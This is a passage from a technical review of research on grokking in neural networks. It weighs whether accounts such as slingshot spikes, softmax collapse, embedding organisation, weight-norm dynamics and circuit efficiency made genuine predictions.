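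If training were a random search, about 6.7% of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time, but Barak and colleagues saw no run finish far ahead of the median. Widening the network should also speed up a random search by adding more chances to find the answer, but they found no further gain in speed beyond a certain width. The starting weights did affect how long a run took. However, runs that started from the same weights and used different random batches had very similar learning curves, so training did not find the answer through noise in the batches.

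They also worked out what the network was doing while its accuracy stayed flat. In an idealised version, the inputs fall into k groups with one relevant sign in each, and the network multiplies together k weighted sums. On average, the gradient acts only on the relevant weights. If every weight starts at 1, each relevant weight w grows according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}, \qquad\text{so for } k=3,\quad w = \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

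w takes half of the available time to double, 90% to reach 10 and 99% to reach 100. With 10,000 signs per group, the irrelevant weights typically contribute about 100 in total, which masks the relevant weight's contribution until w is in the tens. The network therefore does little better than chance for well over 90% of the run, although w grows the whole time.

These experiments mostly used fresh examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise and didn't strictly grok. Barak and colleagues did observe grokking when they used a small fixed training set with weight decay. The tests for luck therefore refute random search for a process closely related to grokking, but don't directly rule out a walk along a zero-loss surface. The random-search theory has no successful predictions, though.

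### Loss spikes

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, noticed that long training runs are often far from calm. They repeated the modular division experiment without weight decay, using Adam, the optimiser behind most grokking results. For each weight, Adam takes a step of

$$\mu\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

where μ is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. Because of the division, a weight with a tiny gradient can still move at nearly full speed.

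After the network fitted its training data, the weights of its last layer grew rapidly. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong again, and the growth levelled off. This cycle, called a slingshot, repeated many times. The network's internal features barely changed while the last layer grew, but changed quickly at the spikes, when test accuracy often jumped too. Without explicit regularisation, grokking occurred almost only in runs with slingshots.

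Thilak and colleagues suspected that the weights had entered a region where the loss curves too sharply for Adam. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, a simplified version of Adam is guaranteed to converge if the curvature is below 2ε/μ. They therefore predicted that a larger ε would remove the slingshots, and it did. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the division network had no slingshots and showed no sign of generalising after 500,000 steps. This could reasonably count as a forecast, although the prediction and the test were published together.

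But the forecast is about slingshots, and the experiment is weaker evidence that slingshots cause grokking. If a gradient stays at about 10⁻⁹, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes Adam's steps about 900 times smaller. The network may have failed to generalise because it had almost stopped learning. Stochastic gradient descent also takes very small steps when gradients are small, because it doesn't rescale them, and it produced neither slingshots nor generalisation in 1.5 million steps.

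Thilak and colleagues also report grokking without slingshots in their appendix. When they fixed the length of the last layer's weights and inputs and chose a suitable scale for the outputs, a network learning division trained stably and still generalised late. With enough weight decay, networks generalised quickly and without slingshots. They concluded that keeping the weights from growing without limit may matter most, and said they had no satisfactory theory of the slingshots.

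Notsawo and colleagues used oscillations much earlier in training to forecast which runs would generalise. They trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps, and compared this with test accuracy at step 10,000. Maps of the two measures across these combinations looked similar. For simplicity, they counted every run that generalised as grokking, even if the delay was short, so the oscillations forecast whether a run will generalise, not whether the delay will be long.

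The forecast doesn't explain grokking, because the learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the final accuracy, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. Notsawo and colleagues also found that large learning rates increased the oscillations without directly leading to grokking. They suggest that the network is crossing a steep-sided valley of bad solutions, but they based this picture on one-dimensional slices through a space of about 400,000 dimensions and warn readers to interpret such slices carefully.

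### Falling complexity

A memorised table takes longer to describe than the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder", so perhaps a network first finds a complicated solution and then slowly simplifies it. Several measurements fit this idea. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui) cites a 2023 study in which a complexity measure called the linear mapping number fell as networks generalised. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Humayun and colleagues that networks often become robust to deliberately altered inputs in a transition resembling grokking.

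A measure that changes at the right time may be unrelated to the cause, as the prime-number theory showed. Researchers can also easily make a theoretical curve rise at the right time. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, proved that a network classifies a test example correctly if the example lies within a certain distance of a training example. This distance grows as the weight norm and the sharpness of the loss fall. They then plotted a "predicted" accuracy curve that closely matched a real run on modular addition.

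To draw the curve, however, they assumed that the relevant quantity falls as a − b log₁₀(t), where t is the training step, a = 1,925 and b = 500, instead of using the measured norm and sharpness. The quantity therefore reaches zero at about step 7,080, whatever the network is doing. They also assumed a bell-shaped distribution for the distances between test and training examples. With their constants, this after-the-fact fit gives an accuracy of about 10% at step 5,000 and nearly 100% at step 7,000.

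Their intervention is more useful. They added random noise to the inputs during training, which should make a network more robust, and the network generalised sooner. It also began treating a + b and b + a alike soon after fitting its training examples, whereas an ordinary network didn't do so until it grokked, even on the examples it had trained on. Tan and Huang got an even larger speed-up by directly penalising different answers to a + b and b + a. The benefit of noise may therefore come from learning this symmetry rather than from robustness in general.

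Miller and colleagues looked for grokking in models far simpler than a neural network. In one experiment, they fitted a linear regression with four inputs (x, x², x³ and the sine of 100x) to two training points. The target depended only on x, but they started the weight on x at 0.0005 and the other three at 0.9. The model soon fitted both points using the wrong inputs. Weight decay then slowly shrank the weights on those inputs, and test accuracy caught up with training accuracy after about 2,000 epochs.

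They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict a new example from its similarity to known ones. One of these models had only two settings to learn, so they could map its whole loss landscape. It grokked when training started near a complicated solution with low error and had to move to a simpler one. It didn't grok from the other two starting points they tried.

Finally, they lengthened the delay in neural networks by adding between 10 and 40 random, uninformative bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks mod 7. The gap between fitting and generalising grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. They argue that each added bit gives the network more ways to memorise the training set, but no new simple solution.

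The theory implies that any model with a choice between complicated and simple solutions could grok, but Miller and colleagues proposed the mechanism to explain results they already had. The Gaussian processes and the added bits are therefore fits after the fact. The idea of adding bits came from earlier work on sparse parity, where only some of the inputs are relevant. Prieto and colleagues later tried the reverse by replacing the usual 113-entry code for each number in modular addition with a random 14-bit code, which makes memorising harder. Training and test accuracy then rose together. This is a fairly good test of the idea that extra inputs lengthen the delay, although it doesn't single out complexity as the reason.

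The linear regression is a counterexample to any theory that claims to cover all grokking but relies on something a linear model lacks. It has no circuits and can't learn new features. It also has no softmax whose rounding errors could matter, and it had no slingshots because Miller and colleagues trained it with stochastic gradient descent. The Gaussian process with two settings is hard to reconcile with the claim that good solutions lie in a spherical shell of weight norms, because its landscape had no such shell.

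But these results don't show that the theories are wrong about transformers, because training on two points from a deliberately bad start is very different from learning an arithmetic table. "Grokking" is also a loose enough term to cover delays with different causes. In the linear and Gaussian-process classifiers, the delay vanished when Miller and colleagues removed the complexity penalty, but the complexity theory has exceptions too, since some neural networks grok without any explicit penalty. Miller and colleagues therefore don't claim that their mechanism is the only route to grokking.

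### Rounding error in the softmax

A network that classifies gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_y is the score of the correct answer, its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq y} e^{\,z_k-z_y}}.$$

Computers usually store these numbers in float32, a format that keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. When the correct score leads the others by more than about 16, the sum in the formula is lost to rounding. The probability becomes exactly 1, the loss becomes exactly 0, and the gradient that should raise the correct score vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

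Scores grow this large because, once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss just by scaling them up. If two possible answers have scores of 2 and 0, the network gives the correct one a probability of 88%. Multiplying both scores by ten changes no answer, but raises that probability so close to 1 that float32 rounds it to 1. Prieto and colleagues found that after networks had fitted the training data, their updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights, especially in the last layer.

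This accounts for the known puzzle of why networks can generalise without weight decay when they have plenty of data but not when they have little. On modular addition, networks trained without weight decay on larger shares of the addition table began to generalise, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. With the more precise float64 format, collapse came later and test accuracy rose higher. With 40% of the table, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all, even in float64.

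Prieto and colleagues then devised two fixes with opposite effects on the delay. StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With StableMax and no weight decay, networks that had been stuck at chance grokked after the usual long delay. Their weight norm rose substantially as they generalised, so a shrinking norm isn't necessary for grokking.

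Their other fix, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that only rescales the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta^\top \nabla L}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta,$$

where θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. With this change, the delay disappeared. A transformer learning subtraction mod 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay. So rounding error stops some networks from ever grokking, while the delay comes from time spent scaling up the scores. Weight decay pulls directly against this scaling, and once further scaling costs more than it saves, the remaining updates can improve the solution.

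Nobody had tried these fixes on grokking before, so both results might count as predictions, although the theory and its tests were again published together. The ⊥Grad result is more convincing because ⊥Grad removes only the component that causes the problem according to the theory. StableMax prevents the rounding error but also changes the loss, and the new loss might favour generalisation for some other reason.

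Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, separated these two effects by rewriting the standard calculation so that it never adds the tiny sum to 1. This leaves the loss mathematically unchanged but preserves the gradient. On the task a² + b² mod 97, without weight decay, a network with the standard calculation reached 61% test accuracy, then fell to 23% when it hit the rounding limit. With the corrected calculation, it reached 85%, so rounding error alone can greatly reduce test accuracy.

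### Where the spikes come from

The rounding error also explains the slingshots. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed them by calculating only the loss in float64 and the rest of the network in float32. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the scores for one example add up to zero. Softmax collapse sets the gradient on the correct score to zero but leaves the small ones on the wrong scores, so the last layer slowly drifts. The drift changes the features, which reinforces it, until some examples fall back below the rounding limit and their missing gradients suddenly return.

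By then, Adam has received only tiny gradients for a long time, so v is very small and the next step is very large. From the rounding limit and the measured size of the earlier gradients, Liu, Cao and colleagues calculated that a typical weight should move by about 0.0004 at a spike. Most of the largest changes in the last layer were close to that size, which is more than 40 times the usual update. The same calculation worked when they changed Adam's averaging settings. Thilak and colleagues had already observed the spikes, so this is a precise independent derivation. It also explains why a large ε helps, since ε limits the size of the step.

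Barron and colleagues also derived a limit on the correct score's lead over all the others combined, m, in networks with weight decay. The gradients shrink as e^(−m), and Adam's steps shrink too once the gradients fall below ε, so m should stop growing near log(1/ε). This formula, which has no fitted constants, gives 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8 for ε of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, and trained networks reached 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. It also implies that m would grow just past the float32 rounding limit of 16.6 with the default ε, but stop just short of it with an ε of 10⁻⁷.

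Whether the spikes help a network to generalise depends on the setup. On modular division without weight decay, Liu, Cao and colleagues saw test accuracy jump at each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 steps. This may be how Power and colleagues' division run generalised without weight decay. But on addition mod 31 with weight decay, Barron and colleagues found that networks grokked faster without the spikes, and their final accuracy averaged 100% instead of 94%. They suggest that spikes help mainly when a network normalises its features before the last layer and has no weight decay. In that case, each spike enlarges the weights, which makes later updates relatively smaller, much like a cut in the learning rate.

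Softmax collapse can't occur in networks trained on squared error, because they have no softmax, yet some shallow networks of this kind grok without regularisation. Prieto and colleagues point out that these networks can't keep lowering their loss by scaling up their outputs, because the outputs soon overshoot the target. But they also found that networks with more hidden layers didn't generalise in the same settings, which rounding in the softmax can't explain.

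## Grokking as slow learning of representations or slow shrinking of weights

In 2022, overlapping teams in MIT's physics department proposed two other accounts of grokking. One attributes the delay to the network slowly arranging its embeddings in a useful pattern, and the other to the weights slowly shrinking to a suitable size. Both led to new experiments, so they are good accounts to check for real predictions.

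### Numbers as particles

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, built a toy network for ordinary addition, without the wrap-around of modular addition. It gives each number an embedding, adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. The embeddings start at random positions, and training adjusts both them and the decoder.

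Suppose the training set contains 1 + 5 and 2 + 4. The decoder must give the same answer to both. If it never gives the same answer to two different inputs, the two embedding sums have to coincide:

$$E_1 + E_5 = E_2 + E_4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_2 - E_1 = E_5 - E_4.$$

The gap from 1 to 2 must therefore equal the gap from 4 to 5. With enough ties of this kind, all the gaps are equal and the numbers sit evenly spaced on a line. For the numbers 0 to 5 there are 21 different sums, counting 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 as one, and seven of them are enough:

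- 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 make the gap from 0 to 1 equal the gap from 3 to 4.
- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 make the gap from 0 to 1 equal the gap from 1 to 2.
- 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 make the gap from 1 to 2 equal the gap from 4 to 5.
- 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 make the gap from 2 to 3 equal the gap from 3 to 4.

(The paper counts eight because it lists 2 + 4 twice.) The network can now answer 2 + 2 without having seen it, because 2 + 2 maps to the same point as 1 + 3. It still can't answer 2 + 3, since no training example added up to 5. Adding 0 + 5 to the training set would let it answer both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4.

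To describe how the embeddings reach the line, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues used an effective theory, which is a physicist's term for a simplified model that leaves out most of a system's details. The embeddings move like particles joined by springs, and they roll downhill on

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{Z_0}\,\Big\langle\, |E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n|^2 \,\Big\rangle, \qquad Z_0 = \sum_k |E_k|^2,$$

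where the average runs over pairs of training examples with the same sum. Dividing by Z₀ keeps the total size of the embeddings constant, so the particles can't satisfy every tie by collapsing onto one point. The decoder doesn't appear in the formula at all. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues assumed this loss as an approximation, and motivated it in an appendix for a linear decoder that learns much more slowly than the embeddings.

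### How much data fixes the line

The addition table for the numbers 0 to 9 has 55 entries, counting a + b and b + a as one. For any training set drawn from the table, we can use linear algebra to check whether the ties between pairs with equal sums force the numbers' embeddings onto a line. The probability that they do rises sharply when the training set covers about 40% of the table, or 22 entries. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues then trained toy networks and counted the steps until more than 95% of the possible ties held in the embeddings. This count also changed abruptly at about 40%.

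Less data was already known to lengthen the delay, so the theory's critical amount of data counts as an independent derivation. The 40% figure is stronger evidence for the theory because it uses no constant measured in a trained network. It could count as a forecast, although the calculation and the measurement appeared together, and the toy network had the theory's main assumption (that embeddings are added) built into it. The figure also applies only to this table. In the same paper, the threshold for combining rearrangements of three objects was about 50%, and a transformer learning addition mod 113 later needed about 25%.

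The theory also predicts that the slowest part of the motion takes about 1/(λη) steps, where η is the learning rate of the embeddings and λ is the stiffness of the weakest spring-like mode. More training examples tend to raise λ. Below the critical fraction, λ is usually zero, so the line never forms. The trained networks followed this trend, but their step counts didn't match the predicted ones, possibly because the theory leaves out the decoder.

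*GenEFT* (Baek, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) extended the argument about data to yes-or-no relations, such as "greater than" among 30 items in an unknown order. There are 30! possible orders, and each yes-or-no example supplies at most one bit of information, so a network needs at least log₂(30!) ≈ 108 of the 900 examples to identify the right order. Trained networks roughly matched the theoretical accuracy curve but needed somewhat more data, partly because they also had to learn that the relation is an ordering.

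### Four phases

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues also trained networks over a grid of learning rates and weight decays and sorted the results into four phases. In this table, success means accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Fits the training data | Generalises | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | none to measure |
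| Confusion | no | no | none to measure |

Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation on the addition and permutation tasks. One interpretation is that the embeddings and the decoder compete. A fast, powerful decoder can learn the right answers even when the embeddings are badly placed, which leaves little pressure to organise them. Weakening the decoder should therefore help, and in a transformer learning addition mod 53, heavy dropout (switching off random units during training) cut the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps. But dropout is a standard remedy for overfitting, so this result would be expected under many rival theories too.

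The diagram's boundaries came from the grid search, and none of the diagram came from the effective theory, which has no competing decoder. The boundary between comprehension and grokking is just the 1,000-step cut-off. The diagram also changed between the toy model and the transformer, because some weight decay on the decoder greatly sped up generalisation only in the transformer. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues conjectured that the transformer's much larger embeddings caused this difference, an explanation fitted after the fact.

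Two years later, Baek and colleagues derived one of the boundaries. They considered two items that belong together, such as 4 and 7 when the task is to spot equal remainders after division by 3. If c is the distance between their embeddings and a is the decoder's sensitivity to that distance, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -2\eta_D\,c^2 a, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = -\eta_E\,a^2 c,$$

where η_D and η_E are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. The quantity a²/(2η_D) − c²/η_E never changes during training. If it is positive, the distance shrinks to zero, the embeddings merge and the network generalises. If it is negative, the decoder loses its sensitivity first and the embeddings stay apart, which means memorisation. For given starting values, only the ratio of the learning rates matters, so the boundary should be a straight line of slope 1 on logarithmic axes.

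Networks trained on three different relations had boundaries with about that slope. The earlier diagrams showed that fast decoders memorise, but the slope is a more exact claim, and the tasks were new. The derivation doesn't separate grokking from generalisation without a delay, so it explains where networks fail to generalise but not why some generalise late.

### Tidy embeddings that don't generalise

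For modular addition, the useful pattern is a circle instead of a line, and in transformers the circle becomes visible as test accuracy rises. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) found that one small model, trained without weight decay, started to generalise and then switched to memorising with periodic embeddings, so a well-organised representation is not sufficient for generalisation. They also point to networks that solve modular addition with less circular embeddings, so it is not necessary either.

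Timing is another difficulty. *Some thoughts on Grokking*, a post by a co-author of the effective theory, describes a transformer learning addition mod 59 in which the circle existed very early, though nearby numbers were out of order. If that is typical, only the ordering of nearby numbers could be learned slowly enough to explain the delay.

The theory does have a partial defence. On a line, two pairs with the same sum land on exactly the same point. On a circle, they land on the same line through the centre but at different distances from it, because

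$$(\cos\alpha,\sin\alpha)+(\cos\beta,\sin\beta) = 2\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big).$$

The decoder therefore has to learn to ignore the distance, and if it doesn't, a network with a perfect circle can still fail. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of a good arrangement leaves out what the decoder does. This omission makes Pearce and colleagues' model less of a contradiction, but it means that the proof for the line doesn't explain generalisation in the task that made grokking famous.

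### An L-shaped loss and a U-shaped loss

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark summarized a network by one number, its weight norm. They trained the network as well as possible at each of many fixed norms and recorded the training and test losses. On small datasets, the training loss plotted against the norm was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero above some value. The test loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point at a moderate norm. They called the region around that point the Goldilocks zone, a name from earlier work by Fort and Scherlis.

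A network that starts with a norm well above the zone finds a solution that fits the training data almost at once, since such solutions are plentiful there. The training loss is then flat, and only weight decay still moves the norm. With weight decay γ and time t measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\gamma w, \qquad w(t) = w_0\,e^{-\gamma t}, \qquad t_c = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c},$$

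where w₀ is the starting norm, w_c is the norm of the zone and t_c is the time needed to get there. At Nanda and colleagues' setting, where weight decay alone halves the norm about every 700 steps, a network that starts at eight times the right norm needs three halvings, or about 2,080 steps. Half as much weight decay doubles the wait.

They checked the 1/γ rule in three settings. A small network that learned to imitate another took the same time to fit its training data at every weight decay from 0.03 to 1, while its time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay. The rule also held for a transformer learning addition mod 113, over a roughly hundredfold range of weight decay. On MNIST, it held only between about 0.1 and 1. Very strong decay disrupted learning, and below 0.1 networks generalised sooner than predicted, perhaps because training itself tends towards smaller norms.

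As Liu, Michaud and Tegmark note, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari had already reported in 2020 that networks take a time proportional to 1/γ to reach their best test performance. The rule is thus an independent derivation. (Later work turned it into more detailed formulas for the delay.)

The account needs an addition to explain arithmetic, where networks grok from an ordinary starting norm, so Liu, Michaud and Tegmark returned to the embeddings. When the embeddings are placed randomly, the decoder must learn on the order of p² separate cases, which takes large weights, but it needs to learn only about p once they are well organised. A starting norm that suits random embeddings is too large for organised ones, so the norm first grows as the network memorises and then shrinks as it generalises. On MNIST, the raw images are already a good enough representation, which would explain why grokking doesn't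 normally occur there. This part of the account is sensible, but it was fitted afterwards, since the results on both arithmetic and MNIST were already known.

### Creating and removing the delay

If a large starting norm causes grokking, then enlarging the initial weights should produce it on ordinary data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tried this on three kinds of data, with small training sets because the mismatch between the L and the U is larger there:

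- For images, they trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits with enlarged initial weights. It fitted them quickly, and test accuracy improved much later.
- For text, they trained a network to classify 1,000 film reviews from the IMDb dataset, with initial weights six times the usual size. It fitted them within 100 steps and began to generalise at around 1,000.
- For molecules, they trained a network on 200 examples from QM9, a database of small molecules, with initial weights three times the usual size. Test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps.

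Nobody had reported grokking on such data before, and the method for producing it came from the account, so this is probably the clearest forecast of new instances in the early grokking literature. The forecast was less risky than it looks, because earlier studies had found that networks with large initial weights fit their data easily and generalise badly. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had also measured the test loss at many fixed norms on the same datasets. Since the loss was lower at smaller norms, and weight decay is known to shrink the norm, a late improvement was close to inevitable.

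Two of the experiments also leave questions open. The comparison network for film reviews had ordinary initial weights and no weight decay, while the one with enlarged weights had a weight decay of 1, so two settings changed at once. The molecule network had no weight decay, so by the simple account it should have stayed where it was. The proposed explanation for why it did not is some implicit regularisation, which was not measured.

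A smaller prediction came from a reviewer's concern that the network grokked MNIST only because it used squared error. The measured zone was wider with the usual cross-entropy loss, which implied that grokking would need even larger initial weights. The prediction held when the network started with weights 100 times the usual size and trained on 200 images. Test accuracy rose to 30–40%, stalled, and later climbed to about 75%.

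Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also tried the reverse experiment, removing grokking from modular addition. They started a transformer at 0.8 times its usual norm and rescaled the weights after every step to keep it there. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. The new condition followed directly from their account, and it worked, so this should also count as a forecast, although again the theory and the test were published together.

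But the experiment fits Prieto and colleagues' explanation equally well, because holding the norm fixed also prevents the rescaling of the weights that they blamed for the delay.

### Grokking at high and rising norms

The account implies that a network can't grok while its norm moves away from the zone. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, tested this by reversing the penalty. Golechha took the MNIST setup, with 1,000 images and initial weights eight times the usual size, and changed the loss to

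$$L' = L - \delta\sum_i w_i^2, \qquad \delta = 2\times 10^{-10},$$

which rewards larger weights. The coefficient looks negligible, but the optimiser enlarges small gradients, so a steady push can matter once the training loss is flat. The norm kept rising, and the network still generalised late.

The study is small, Golechha found δ by manual search, and the paper describes the loss as cross-entropy in the main text but as squared error in the appendix. But one clear case is enough to refute the claim that the norm must fall, and others have since appeared. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay grokked while their norms rose throughout. Prieto and colleagues saw the same with their modified softmax.

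A falling norm is also a poor predictor of when a network will generalise. In *Deep Grokking* (2024), networks of different depths had nearly the same smoothly falling norm but generalised very differently. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) propose more broadly that if a solution that generalises has some property, such as mostly zero weights, a weak penalty favouring that property can produce grokking. Weight decay would be the special case in which the property is a small norm.

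Golechha concluded that the weight norm is correlated with grokking but doesn't cause it. That goes too far, since a cause can be sufficient without being necessary. The correlation is strong when weight decay is used. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 sampled runs had a real delay, and in all 14 the norm was lower at generalisation than when the network first fitted its training data, typically by more than half. How fast the norm fell predicted when a run would generalise, but its value at the first fit didn't. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five networks of equal width grokked at similar norms and takes this as support for a threshold.

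Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether such a threshold exists. Their small networks, learning addition mod 59, normally grokked at a norm of about 55. After the networks had memorised their data, they held the norm at different multiples of this value. The median network generalised after 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 4,077 at 1.00, 13,426 at 1.15 and about 28,000 at 1.30. The delay grew roughly exponentially over most of this range, but no setting prevented grokking. With a limit of 20,000 steps, the networks at the highest setting would have appeared to fail completely to generalise.

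This evidence supports Golechha's view that there is no zone a network must enter, but also *Omnigrok*'s view that the norm strongly affects the delay. Truong and colleagues also found that starting with small weights alone didn't help, because the norm returned to its usual course. Holding the norm low did help, but no more than stronger weight decay that led to the same norm. The slowdown at high norms is therefore more informative, because weight decay can't hold a network there.

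The effect depends on the architecture. Many transformers contain layer normalisation, which rescales the network's signals and so cancels much of the effect of larger weights. In a transformer with these layers, holding the norm of one group of weights high delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. The steep slowdown returned in a transformer without the layers. Golechha trained a plain network on images, a case that Truong and colleagues didn't test, so it remains open whether the network's rising norm also slowed it down.

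## Grokking as competition between memorising and generalising circuits

The weight norm is a single number for the whole network, so it can't show which parts of the network use the weights or what those parts compute. Interpretability researchers study these parts directly, and in networks learning modular addition they found a mechanism that grows while the network still fails on new examples. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind proposed that grokking happens when a mechanism of this kind displaces one that memorises. Their theory led them to two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

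### What a grokked network computes

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their one-layer transformer adds mod 113 after it has grokked. It treats numbers as angles. For each of a few frequencies k, the network converts a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, does the same for b, and combines the results using the school formulas for sin(A + B) and cos(A + B). The score of a possible answer c is then

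$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right).$$

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. A single frequency separates the answers poorly, since with k = 1 an answer off by one still scores 0.998. With the frequencies 6, 16 and 49, the right answer scores 3 and an answer off by one scores 0.66. The highest score among the 112 wrong answers is 2.52, for an answer off by 21.

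Anyone who knows this formula can measure how much of a network's output comes from it. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric part grew smoothly long after the network had fitted its training data, and began growing before test accuracy jumped. This is hard to reconcile with the random-walk account, in which the network reaches a good solution by chance.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found something similar on sparse parity, where only a few inputs determine the label. A sparse subnetwork produced the scores that generalised, and it grew as the network grokked. They describe grokking as a competition between this subnetwork and a dense one.

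*To Grok or Not to Grok* adds evidence from pruning neurons in networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers mixed in. Removing the neurons that memorised lowered accuracy on the corrupted examples and raised it on the clean ones, so memorisation and generalisation must rely on at least partly separate neurons. Weight decay pushed all the neurons towards representations that generalise.

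### Efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* why training should favour either a memorising or a generalising mechanism when both already give the right answers on the training set. They define a circuit as any internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores, and call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores with a smaller weight norm.

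After a network fits its training data, larger scores still lower the training loss, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Suppose a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit produce the same scores on the training data, but the generalising one needs half the weight norm. Relying more on the generalising circuit and less on the memorising one then reduces the weight penalty without changing the training loss. Training can therefore keep lowering the penalty after a perfect fit, and test accuracy rises as a side effect.

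On this account, grokking needs three ingredients:

- The network can fit the training data with a circuit that generalises or with one that memorises.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger had listed similar ingredients earlier that year, with a general "inductive bias" in place of efficiency.

Varma and colleagues checked that the ingredients suffice by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one that generalises and one that memorises, each multiplied by an adjustable strength w. If a table has norm P at strength 1, they assumed a norm of w^(1/κ)P at strength w. (In a plain ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ.) Training then minimises

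$$L(w_G+w_M)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(w_G^{2/\kappa}P_G^2+w_M^{2/\kappa}P_M^2\right),$$

where L is the ordinary training loss, α sets the weight decay, and G and M stand for generalising and memorising. If κ is 2 or more, the best solution gives all the strength to the cheaper table. If κ is below 2, both tables keep some, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). In the simulation κ was 1.2 and the memorising table cost twice as much, so the optimum makes the generalising table eight times as strong.

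The simulated test loss fell late, as in grokking. When Varma and colleagues made the generalising table the less efficient one, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. But they set the speeds by hand, making the initial push on the generalising table 200 times weaker. The theory explains why a network would eventually switch, but the slowness that produces the delay is an assumption, and they list its cause among the open puzzles.

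They also tracked the two circuits during a real training run on modular addition, counting everything outside the trigonometric formula as memorisation. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm was at its highest. By step 1,500 the norm had fallen, and the trigonometric circuit gave the right answers larger scores than the rest of the network did. Test loss began to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. This run is weak evidence for the theory, because they developed it partly from measurements like these. The method also tends to attribute some of the memorising circuit's contribution to the trigonometric circuit.

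### A critical amount of data

The new predictions came from considering how efficiency changes when the training set grows by one example. If a circuit already gets the new example right, it needs no extra weight. A generalising circuit should therefore need the same weight for 1,000 examples as for 10,000, whereas a memorising circuit needs more for almost every addition. With only a handful of examples, memorising should need less weight than generalising, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient.

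To test the two trends, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on large parts of the addition table. From the second group, they kept only the networks in which the trigonometric formula supplied more than 95% of the output. For a given score, the weight norm of the memorising networks rose with the size of the training set, while that of the generalising networks stayed flat. Both trends matched the prediction, but neither was a very risky test, because storing more random labels should require a larger norm, and networks selected for using the same algorithm should need about the same norm. The results also varied a lot between random seeds, perhaps because some sets of frequencies need a smaller norm than others.

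### Ungrokking

If the critical size exists, cutting the training set below it should make memorising the more efficient option again, even for a network that has already grokked. Such a network already answers all the remaining examples correctly, so there is no obvious reason for it to change, but the theory predicts that under weight decay it should slowly replace its general solution with a memorised one. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking.

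"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" (Varma et al., 2023) describes networks trained on all 12,769 entries of the addition table mod 113, then trained further on only a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. Test accuracy dropped sharply as subset size decreased, though with subsets of about 800 to 1,000 examples some networks reached an intermediate accuracy of about 70%.

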